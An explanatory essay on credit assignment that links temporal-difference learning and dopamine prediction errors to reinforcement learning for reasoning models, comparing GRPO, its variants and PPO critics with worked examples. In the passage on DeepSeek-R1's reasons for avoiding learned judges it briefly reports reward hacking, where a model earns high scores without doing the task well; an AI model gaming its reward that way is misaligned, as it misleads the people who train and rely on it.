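# Outcome rewards, temporal-difference learning and process rewards: how brains and reasoning models assign credit to steps

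## Background: one reward, many steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in a sequence led to a result, and strengthening or weakening each step accordingly. It is hard when the result arrives only at the end. Anything that learns by trial and error faces this problem, including animals and computer programs.

When a language model trains on competition mathematics, it writes its solution as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a program then marks the final answer right or wrong. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, a solution takes roughly 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and about 23,000 on average when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 attempts the AIME, an American high-school competition. Agents, which are models that call tools and read the results over many turns,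 run longer still. In one software-engineering set-up in the survey, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Each attempt gets a single mark, which doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from one slip in otherwise good work or whether a right answer followed pages that contributed nothing.

A thirsty mouse can face a smaller version of the problem. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) released an odor in front of a mouse for one second, waited two more seconds and then delivered a drop of water. Over several sessions, the mice learned to lick before the water arrived. To learn this, the brain has to connect the water to an odor that ended two seconds earlier.

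The mouse only has to predict the water, which comes whatever it does, but the language model has to change what it writes. A rat looking for food in a maze has to predict reward and also change its actions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) used this example in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* to explain why it is hard to assign credit to steps. The rat may not discover that it took a wrong turn until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and the dead end doesn't show which turn was the mistake.

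### The basic terms

A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the prompt or first cue to the final answer or reward. A *step* is any unit within a trajectory that can receive its own credit, such as a token, a line of reasoning, a tool call or a turn in a maze. The *policy* is the learner's current way of choosing steps. Formally, it is the probability of each possible action in each situation, or "state". For a language model, Zhang treats the prompt plus everything written so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the policy is the model's next-token probabilities.

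A *reward*, written r, is a number that the learner receives at some moment. In the mathematics case it is 0 at every token until the last, and then 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A reward of this kind, given once for the result of the whole trajectory, is an *outcome reward*. The *return*, G, is the sum of all rewards from a given moment to the end, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

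G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by about 0.73. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three readings of γ. The learner may value later rewards less, the episode may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step before the reward comes, or γ may only serve to make learning less noisy. He thinks the last reading fits practice best, because researchers usually evaluate trained agents without discounting.

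*Value*, V, is the return expected from a given state onward if the learner keeps behaving as it does now. Jensen illustrates this dependence on behavior with a small grid world in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 for walking off a cliff. Squares beside the cliff have low value for an agent that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because the agent so often falls, but they have high value for an agent that knows the best route. Likewise, a half-finished proof can have high value for a strong model and very low value for a weak one. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no discounting, the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model working on it will finish it correctly.

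The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than the learner's average choice at that point. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time from a certain line, and 70% of the time after writing a particular next line. That next line has an advantage of +0.3. If the line after it lowers the chance to 50%, that line has an advantage of −0.2, even if the model gets the answer right on that occasion.

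### Waiting for the outcome, or correcting one forecast by the next

The learner does not start out knowing these values and has to estimate them from experience. A *Monte Carlo* learner waits until the trajectory is over, looks at the return that actually followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way toward it:

V(now) ← V(now) + α[G − V(now)]

Here α is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far each correction goes. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, for which Richard Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988, makes its correction after a single step. It cannot use G, which is still unknown. In its place it uses the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state the learner has now reached. The gap between this and the old value is the *TD error*, δ:

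δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Correcting a forecast by a later forecast, without waiting for the final outcome, goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, compare the two methods on a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, then sees rain on reaching the car and raises the forecast to 40 minutes. After making good time on the highway, the driver lowers it to 35, but then gets stuck behind a truck and arrives 43 minutes after leaving the office. The table shows the forecast of total travel time at each point and the correction each method would make, with α = 1.

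| Point on the drive | Minutes gone | Forecast of total | Monte Carlo correction | TD correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, rain | 5 | 40 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 35 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The Monte Carlo column shows how far each forecast was from the 43 minutes the trip took, and the TD column shows how far it was from the forecast on the next line. Each Monte Carlo correction equals the sum of the TD corrections from that line down: at the highway exit, 8 = 5 + 3 + 0, and at the office, 13 = 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0. Sutton and Barto prove that this holds in general (with later errors discounted) as long as the estimates stay fixed during the episode. Monte Carlo learning therefore corrects each forecast for everything unexpected that happened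 afterward, while one-step TD learning corrects it only for the change that came next.

A Monte Carlo learner must finish the trip before it learns anything, even if it has sat in a traffic jam for 25 minutes and already knows that the first forecast was badly wrong. The truck was probably a chance event, yet the learner counts the full delay when it corrects every forecast made before the driver met it. A TD learner can start correcting its forecasts during the jam, and it can reuse what it knows. Sutton and Barto suggest imagining a driver who moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. The forecasts from the highway onward are already good, so TD learning can use them immediately to improve the new early forecasts. This only helps if the later forecasts are sound. When they are wrong, as they generally are at the beginning, TD learning passes the error back to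 earlier forecasts. Intermediate methods exist, including some that use eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent activity that let one error correct several earlier steps together.

### How the error moves from reward to cue

The mouse and its odor make the mechanics easy to follow with numbers. The figures here are an illustration and do not come from the recordings. Divide the three seconds into three states: the odor, the first second of the delay and the last second of the delay. Let the water be worth 1, with no discounting and a learning rate of one half, and start every value at 0. The gaps between trials vary, so the mouse cannot tell when the next odor is coming, and the value just before the odor is held at 0 throughout. These are the TD errors at each moment:

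| Trial | Odor starts | 1 second | 2 seconds | Water, at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1 the mouse does not expect the water. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the value of the last second of the delay, which becomes 0.5. On trial 2 there is an error of 0.5 at the two-second mark, before any water has come, because the mouse passes from a state worth 0 into a state worth 0.5. Half of that error is added to the value of the first second of the delay, which becomes 0.25. The water is now half expected, so it produces an error of only 0.5. On trial 3 the error reaches the one-second mark, and on trial 4 it reaches the start of the odor. After many trials every state from the odor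 onward has a value of 1, and the only error occurs when the odor arrives, because the mouse cannot predict it. If the experimenter then withholds the water, the error at three seconds is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

A Monte Carlo learner given the same trials ends with the same values. After trial 1, it raises the values of all three states to 0.5, because the same drop of water followed all three. On trial 2, the forecast therefore jumps by 0.5 at the odor, stays constant through the delay, and falls short of the water by 0.5. Over further trials, the prediction error shrinks at the water and grows at the odor without appearing in between. In simulations by Amo and colleagues, a Monte Carlo model likewise showed no gradual shift, while a TD model showed a small bump of error moving backward in time. Such a bump in a real brain would therefore be a sign of bootstrapping. Its absence would be weaker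 evidence against bootstrapping, since some versions of TD learning also move the error to the cue in one jump.

### What dopamine has to do with it

Midbrain dopamine neurons sit in two neighboring regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and release dopamine through long fibers into the striatum and the frontal cortex. Researchers had associated these cells with reward for decades. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food, and animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for pellets.

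Schultz and colleagues added an account of the timing. Schultz had recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys as they learned to earn fruit juice by touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other signal to mark the time. These three results correspond, in order, to the first row of the table above, the last row, and the −1 for missing water.

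The 1997 paper proposed that dopamine neurons signal the TD error, firing above their resting rate when events turn out better than predicted and below it when they turn out worse. Because the neurons' fibers spread so widely, many brain areas would receive the same signal at about the same time. The signal could correct forecasts and also guide choice, since an animal could learn to repeat whatever it was doing when dopamine rose and avoid whatever it was doing when dopamine fell. But Schultz and colleagues noted that a single broadcast number doesn't identify which stimulus caused it, so an animal with nothing else to go on might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

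The proposal became the standard theory. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the basic resemblance among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. However, researchers still disagree about whether to extend the theory or replace it because of exceptions that the paper also describes.

### Reasoning models and the four positions

A *chain of thought* is the working a language model writes before its final answer. In *reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers*, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests on code. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that pass more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, using an algorithm called GRPO. Zhang notes that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. A *process reward model*,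 or PRM, is a separate model that scores each step of a solution.

Researchers have taken four positions on where credit should go or, in animals, where it does go. The first is to score the outcome by checking the finished answer, and to credit every token in it equally. The second is to learn a running forecast of success and credit each step with the change it makes to that forecast, as a TD learner does and as dopamine neurons do on the standard theory. The third is to have a person or model judge whether each step is right, whatever the final result. The fourth is to start from the reward and look back for causes by asking which events came before it more often than chance would explain.

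## Position one: score the finished answer and credit every token equally

The simplest way to assign credit is to score only the finished answer and give every token the same credit. Researchers who do this argue that right answers are the goal, that a program can check many answers reliably and with little compute, and that nobody can yet check reasoning steps that well. They can hold this view without believing that every token in a right answer helped.

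They also want to leave the model free to find its own methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, suggests that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. Long solutions often contain false starts that the model later corrects. If only the outcome is scored, nobody has to decide whether a false start was a mistake or a useful test.

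### How GRPO turns one mark into credit for every token

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to use less memory and computing power than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to forecast the reward at each token. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the only score arrives at the last one. GRPO drops the value model and compares several answers to the same question.

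One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the 2024 work and 16 for R1.
2. A grader scores each answer. In 2024 the grader was itself a trained model. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek switched to fixed rules, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
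4. The trainer divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
5. Every token in an answer receives that answer's result as its advantage, and training makes the token more or less likely accordingly.

In symbols, answer i with score Rᵢ gives each of its tokens the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The table works this out for groups of 16.

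| Right answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Credit per token in a right answer | Credit per token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | no comparison | no comparison |

A rare success earns a lot of credit, and a rare failure gets a large penalty. When all 16 answers get the same score, the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that discards such groups.

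Generating answers is slow, so trainers usually make several updates from one batch. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions, making one update from each. By the last portion, the model differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio, each token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. It also limits, or "clips", the effect of tokens whose ratio has moved too far from 1.

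### Why equal credit is right on average

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and R(y) the score of that solution. The model's average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

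∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E is the average over solutions that the model writes. The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

∇J = E[Σₜ R(y) ∇log π(yₜ | everything before yₜ)]

The same R(y) multiplies every token's term, so equal credit follows from the goal of raising the average final score. It does not require assuming that all tokens matter equally.

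*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes through this derivation and shows why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so if the baseline b does not depend on which token the model picks, its average contribution is b∇1 = 0. GRPO's group mean breaks this condition slightly because it includes the answer's own score. This multiplies the average gradient by a fixed factor (15/16 in a group of 16) but doesn't change its direction.

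In the background section's example, the model's chance of success rose from 40% to 70% after a good line and fell to 50% after a poor one. With a baseline of 0.4 and no division by the standard deviation, every token gets +0.6 in a right answer and −0.4 in a wrong one. Attempts containing the good line succeed 70% of the time, so the line's average credit is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.3, which equals its advantage.

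The poor line gets 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1 on average. The lines the model could have written there share a fixed total probability, and their average credit is +0.3, so the poor line becomes less likely despite its positive credit. Its advantage is the difference, −0.2. Over enough attempts, equal credit makes each step more or less likely according to its real effect, even though the trainer never estimates that effect.

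### How much noise comes with it

This result holds on average, but a single attempt can be badly misleading. Three in ten attempts with the good line still fail, and training then penalizes the good line along with the rest of the attempt.

The problem grows with the length of the solution. Suppose a model solves a question half the time. The value is 0.5 before it starts and either 1 or 0 at the end, and each token moves it a little. If the values are exact, these moves are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the outcome's variance of 0.25. In a solution of 23,000 tokens, the typical (root-mean-square) move is √(0.25/23,000), or about 0.003. Equal credit gives every token +0.5 or −0.5, about 150 times as much. For a 500-token solution, it is about 22 times as much.

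Averaging removes this noise slowly. Near a 50% success rate, detecting that a step changes the success rate by 30 percentage points takes roughly 20 attempts with the step and 20 without it. Detecting a one-point change takes about 20,000 of each. Real training is probably easier than this, because a few choices (such as which method to try) may account for most of the effect, and what a model learns from one solution carries over to similar choices in others. Zhang considers equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories.

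### What DeepSeek achieved with it

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September. The paper's cleanest test of this approach is a sister model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and gave equal weight to a second reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

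Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and a majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 with extra training stages to fix this, including one on readable examples and a final round with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, and did worse on a Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages helped more with code and following instructions. R1-Zero, trained on outcomes alone, therefore already had most of R1's mathematical ability.

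This is strong evidence that equal credit is enough for large gains. It doesn't show that equal credit is better than step-level credit, because DeepSeek reports no comparable run with step-level rewards at this scale. The starting model also matters. In early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run succeeded with a different 7-billion-parameter model that was already specialized in mathematics, reaching 22.3%.

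*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned judge leads to reward hacking, meaning that the model finds ways to get high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the judge to keep up costs more computing power and complicates the process.

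Only the first two are objections to scoring steps. The third applies to any learned judge, including one that scores only final answers, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. In R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used learned preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also says that its failed attempts don't prove that process reward models can't work.

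The paper also argues against value models on the grounds that a partial solution is a poor guide to the final score, because a model revises or contradicts its earlier writing more often as solutions get longer. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far it relies on the value model's later forecasts in place of the actual outcome. At the common setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where only the actual outcome counts and the forecast serves as a baseline, it nearly caught up. Bootstrapping from later forecasts seems to have hurt in this case, but the comparison covered one model and one kind of task, and a badly trained value model may be the cause.

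### Where GRPO departs from the derivation

GRPO, as DeepSeek first published it, divides by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer. The derivation above includes neither division, and Liu and colleagues argue that both distort training.

Dividing an advantage of −1 by length gives each token −0.001 in a 1,000-token wrong answer, but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token one. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and rewards short right answers more. Liu and colleagues think this bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many researchers had taken as a sign that it was learning to reason better.

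Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Suppose the model answers each question 16 times, and a question's weight is the sum of the absolute values of the credits for those answers. A question with one right answer then has about 23% of the weight of a question with eight right answers if the credits aren't divided by the standard deviation, and about 48% if they are.

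Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems, with similar accuracy. Because they removed both divisions together, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They also found the length bias outside GRPO, in all five of the open-source PPO programs they checked.

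The ratio that corrects for stale answers causes another departure. All tokens in an answer have the same advantage, but each has its own ratio, so their weights in the update differ. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio computed from a single sampled token can't do the statistical job it is there for and mostly adds noise, which builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

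s = (probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the older model)^(1/length)

Every token then gets the same weight, and clipping removes whole answers instead of individual tokens. This brings practice closer to uniform credit. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks in use for the same text had changed, and the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO needed a workaround to train properly, but GSPO did not. The model also improved more with GSPO for the same amount of computing, even though GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba later used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

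The reason for GSPO's success is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a model of the same type with GSPO's clipping of whole answers but without its ratio in the update. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method. The benefit may therefore come mainly from clipping whole answers, and little from the new ratio.

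### Answers that start the same way

Even with uniform credit, GRPO can treat different parts of an answer differently. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that answers in a group often share their opening text. Suppose half of a group of 16 answers are right, and four of the 16 begin with the same sentence. If three of those four are right, the shared sentence gets positive credit three times and negative credit once, so its average credit is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 before any division by the standard deviation. After the four answers diverge, the text in each gets only that answer's credit.

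GRPO in effect estimates the value of that opening by trying it four times, the kind of Monte Carlo estimate that some process reward models use. The paper finds that such overlaps are very common in practice. But once an answer differs from all the others, the rest of its tokens share one score. With 16 answers of 23,000 tokens each, most tokens probably come after that point.

### One bit per attempt

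Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a more basic objection in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model does a lot of work in one attempt but gets a single mark, which training applies to everything it wrote, including any wrong turns on the way to a right answer. A right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit of information on average, even for a 23,000-token solution. It provides less when the result is more predictable, about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds one time in ten and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

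One of DeepSeek's own results supports him. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards for over 10,000 updates, and the model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size reached 72.6% without reinforcement learning, by learning to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. Imitation gives the model a target at every token, but it needs a better model to copy, and outcome rewards were a large part of how DeepSeek had made that model.

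Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that training on many answers makes up for how little information each reward carries. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, yet its AIME accuracy rose fivefold. This was possible because the model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so training mostly had to make its better habits more frequent. Liu and colleagues found that every starting model they tested produced some right answers before any reinforcement learning. In one of their runs, training a small model on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled its accuracy on harder ones. By the same reasoning, outcome rewards will work poorly where the starting model almost never succeeds, since a group with no right answers provides no learning signal.

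Another reply is that more information helps only if it can be trusted. A program that compares a number with the known answer is hard to fool, whereas a learned judge of steps gives the model being trained more feedback but also more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. This argument is strong for competition mathematics but much weaker elsewhere. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and it says reliable graders are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Its data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess earns full credit between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

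### Use in 2026

Researchers were still using equal credit in 2026, including to train agents. *ACLArena* (2026), a September study of agents that learn tasks one after another, uses GSPO at every stage and attributes more stable training on long trajectories to it. *HISPO* (2026), from the same month, accepts that GSPO is more stable but criticizes it for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. Neither paper establishes what the largest AI companies do for their commercial models.

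The case for equal credit is weakest for agents. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions. If the task fails, each correct action gets the same penalty as the wrong call. Of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, 31 are wholly or partly for agents and 21 are for reasoning alone.

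## Position two: learn a running forecast and credit each change in it

The second position is that a learner should predict its chance of success at every point and credit each step with the change it makes to that prediction. A step that raises the prediction gets credit even if the attempt later fails, and a step that doesn't change it gets none.

These credits add up to the final outcome minus the initial forecast. If the forecast starts at 0.4 and the answer is right, they sum to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Equal credit with a baseline of 0.4 gives 0.6 to every token, whereas forecast-based credit divides the 0.6 among the steps according to how much the forecast changed at each one. If the forecasts are exact, each token's credit is its advantage, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result. The trainer then doesn't need thousands of attempts to average out the noise of the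 final outcome.

Credit is harder to assign for agents. When a search tool happens to return a useful page, the forecast rises partly through luck, so the change reflects more than the agent's choice.

### The case from TD learning and from Sutskever

Richard Sutton argues for TD learning on the grounds that a learner should use information as soon as it arrives, as in the example of the drive home. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to language models in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He pointed out that a chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the move was bad. Likewise, a model might spend a thousand steps on one approach to a problem and conclude that it is unpromising. With a value function, training could penalize the decision to take that approach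 long before the model produces an answer.

Sutskever thinks that people have something like a value function built in, and he suggests that evolution hardcoded the way emotions modulate it. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. One remembered case is thin support, and Sutskever was tentative about the idea. He also conceded that a model without a value function can learn anything that a model with one can, "just more slowly". This fits the mathematics of position one, where equal credit is right on average but noisy.

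However, one-step TD learning is not enough for his thousand-step example. The forecast falls at the step where the model concludes that the approach is failing, so a one-step TD error would penalize that step instead of the decision a thousand steps earlier. Over many attempts, the error would move back to the decision, as it did from the water to the odor. To penalize the decision within a single attempt, the learner has to carry errors back over many steps.

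### How a critic assigns credit to tokens

PPO does this with its value model, also called a *critic*. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model or of a reward model. They swap the layer that produces next-token probabilities for a *value head*, which outputs one number at each token. In its simplest form, training then reduces the squared gap between each forecast and the return that followed:

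loss = average over tokens of ½(V − G)²

With one reward at the end and no discounting, G is 1 at every token of an attempt that reached the right answer and 0 at every token of one that didn't. The critic gives similar points similar forecasts, so it can't match both values, and it minimizes its squared error by predicting the success rate. If seven of ten attempts that passed through similar points succeeded, the best forecast is 0.7.

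PPO then turns the forecasts into credit by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. GAE adds up the TD errors from a token onward and shrinks the later ones:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's credit is only its own TD error. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the token's credit is the final outcome minus the forecast at that point.

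If the forecast for a three-step solution starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.5, and the final answer is right, the TD errors are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5.

| λ | Credit for step 1 | Credit for step 2 | Credit for step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 0.95 | +0.56 | +0.28 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.50 |

At λ = 1, the poor second step gets +0.30 because this attempt succeeded. Half of attempts fail from there, and in those the step gets −0.70, so its average credit is still −0.20. At λ = 0, it gets −0.20 every time if the forecasts are exact. If they are wrong, their errors bias the credit when λ is low but only add noise when λ = 1.

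Setting λ to 0.95 or 1 makes little difference over three steps but a large one over a long solution. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the TD error 100 tokens later is weighted by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The final reward appears in the last TD error, so a token 100 places from the end gets almost none of it directly and depends on the critic for the rest. In Sutskever's example, a λ of 0.95 would carry essentially nothing back over a thousand tokens, and a λ of 0.999 about 37%.

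### Why critics failed on long solutions, and what repaired them

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance traced the failure of ordinary PPO to the way developers trained its critic. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a few dozen examples of long reasoning and then trained it on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter and less accurate.

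The first cause was how the critic was initialized. Developers commonly start it from a reward model, which is trained to score a response only at its last token. Such a model gives low scores to unfinished text, so the forecast rises as the answer gets longer, even when the chance of success hasn't changed. GAE adds up these false gains and gives early tokens more undeserved credit than late ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushed the model toward short answers.

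The second cause was λ, which was set to 0.95. With this value, the final reward contributed almost nothing to the critic's training targets at early tokens, so the critic was learning from its own bad forecasts.

They made two repairs. Before training the language model, they kept it frozen while it generated answers, and trained the critic on the actual outcomes. During the main training, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept λ = 0.95 for the language model's credit. With an 8,000-token limit, PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO up to 41.9%. With a 16,000-token limit, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, but the two scored about the same on science questions and programming. Most of the training data was mathematics.

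They also varied λ for the language model's credit while the critic kept learning from outcomes:

| λ for the language model | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

DeepSeek had found the reverse, with PPO doing much better at λ = 1 than at 0.95. The critic's accuracy could explain the difference, since later forecasts help only if they are accurate. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither team tested this explanation directly.

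The same ByteDance group went further in a second paper, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They set λ for the language model according to the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and about 0.999 for one of 23,000 tokens, so errors carry back over roughly 5% of the answer, whatever its length. But the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about two billionths, so the early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

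VAPO combined seven changes to PPO, and the team retrained the model with each one removed. These are some of the scores on the 2024 AIME, all for 32-billion-parameter Qwen models:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-based λ | 45 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported | 47 |
| DAPO, a GRPO variant | 50 |
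| VAPO without extra imitation of right answers | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

So a badly initialized critic was much worse than no critic. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics than it looks, because one of VAPO's seven changes trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that change, the lead shrinks to four points, or about one problem on a 30-problem exam. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61, so the result with all seven changes seems stable.

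### VinePPO: restart from the middle and count successes

A trainer can also measure the chance of success directly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, made use of the fact that a language model can resume from any point if it gets the text so far as its prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, and the trainer splits it into steps at line breaks or, for harder problems, also at punctuation.
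2. From each boundary between steps, the model writes nine fresh continuations.
3. A program checks their final answers. The fraction that are right is the value at that boundary.
4. The value after a step minus the value before it is the step's advantage, and every token in the step gets it.

The continuations only measure value, and the model doesn't train on them. One of the paper's examples asks for g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model should look for the x that makes f(x) equal to 4, but it proposes to find f(4), and that line gets −0.6. The lines after it get 0 because the attempt is already lost, whereas equal credit would have given every line the same penalty.

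The estimates are right on average but noisy. With nine continuations and a success rate near 50%, each value has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.24. If the value at one boundary is too low, the step before it gets too little credit and the step after it gets too much. In another example, two routine, correct lines of algebra get credits of −0.3 and +0.4, which noise could largely explain.

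Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same idea to test PPO's critic. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and generated 256 continuations from each point to get a near-exact value. They counted a forecast as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy reached 65% by the end of training, while the nine-continuation estimates were 70% to 90% accurate throughout. Nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of one half, so that high accuracy must come mainly from points where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

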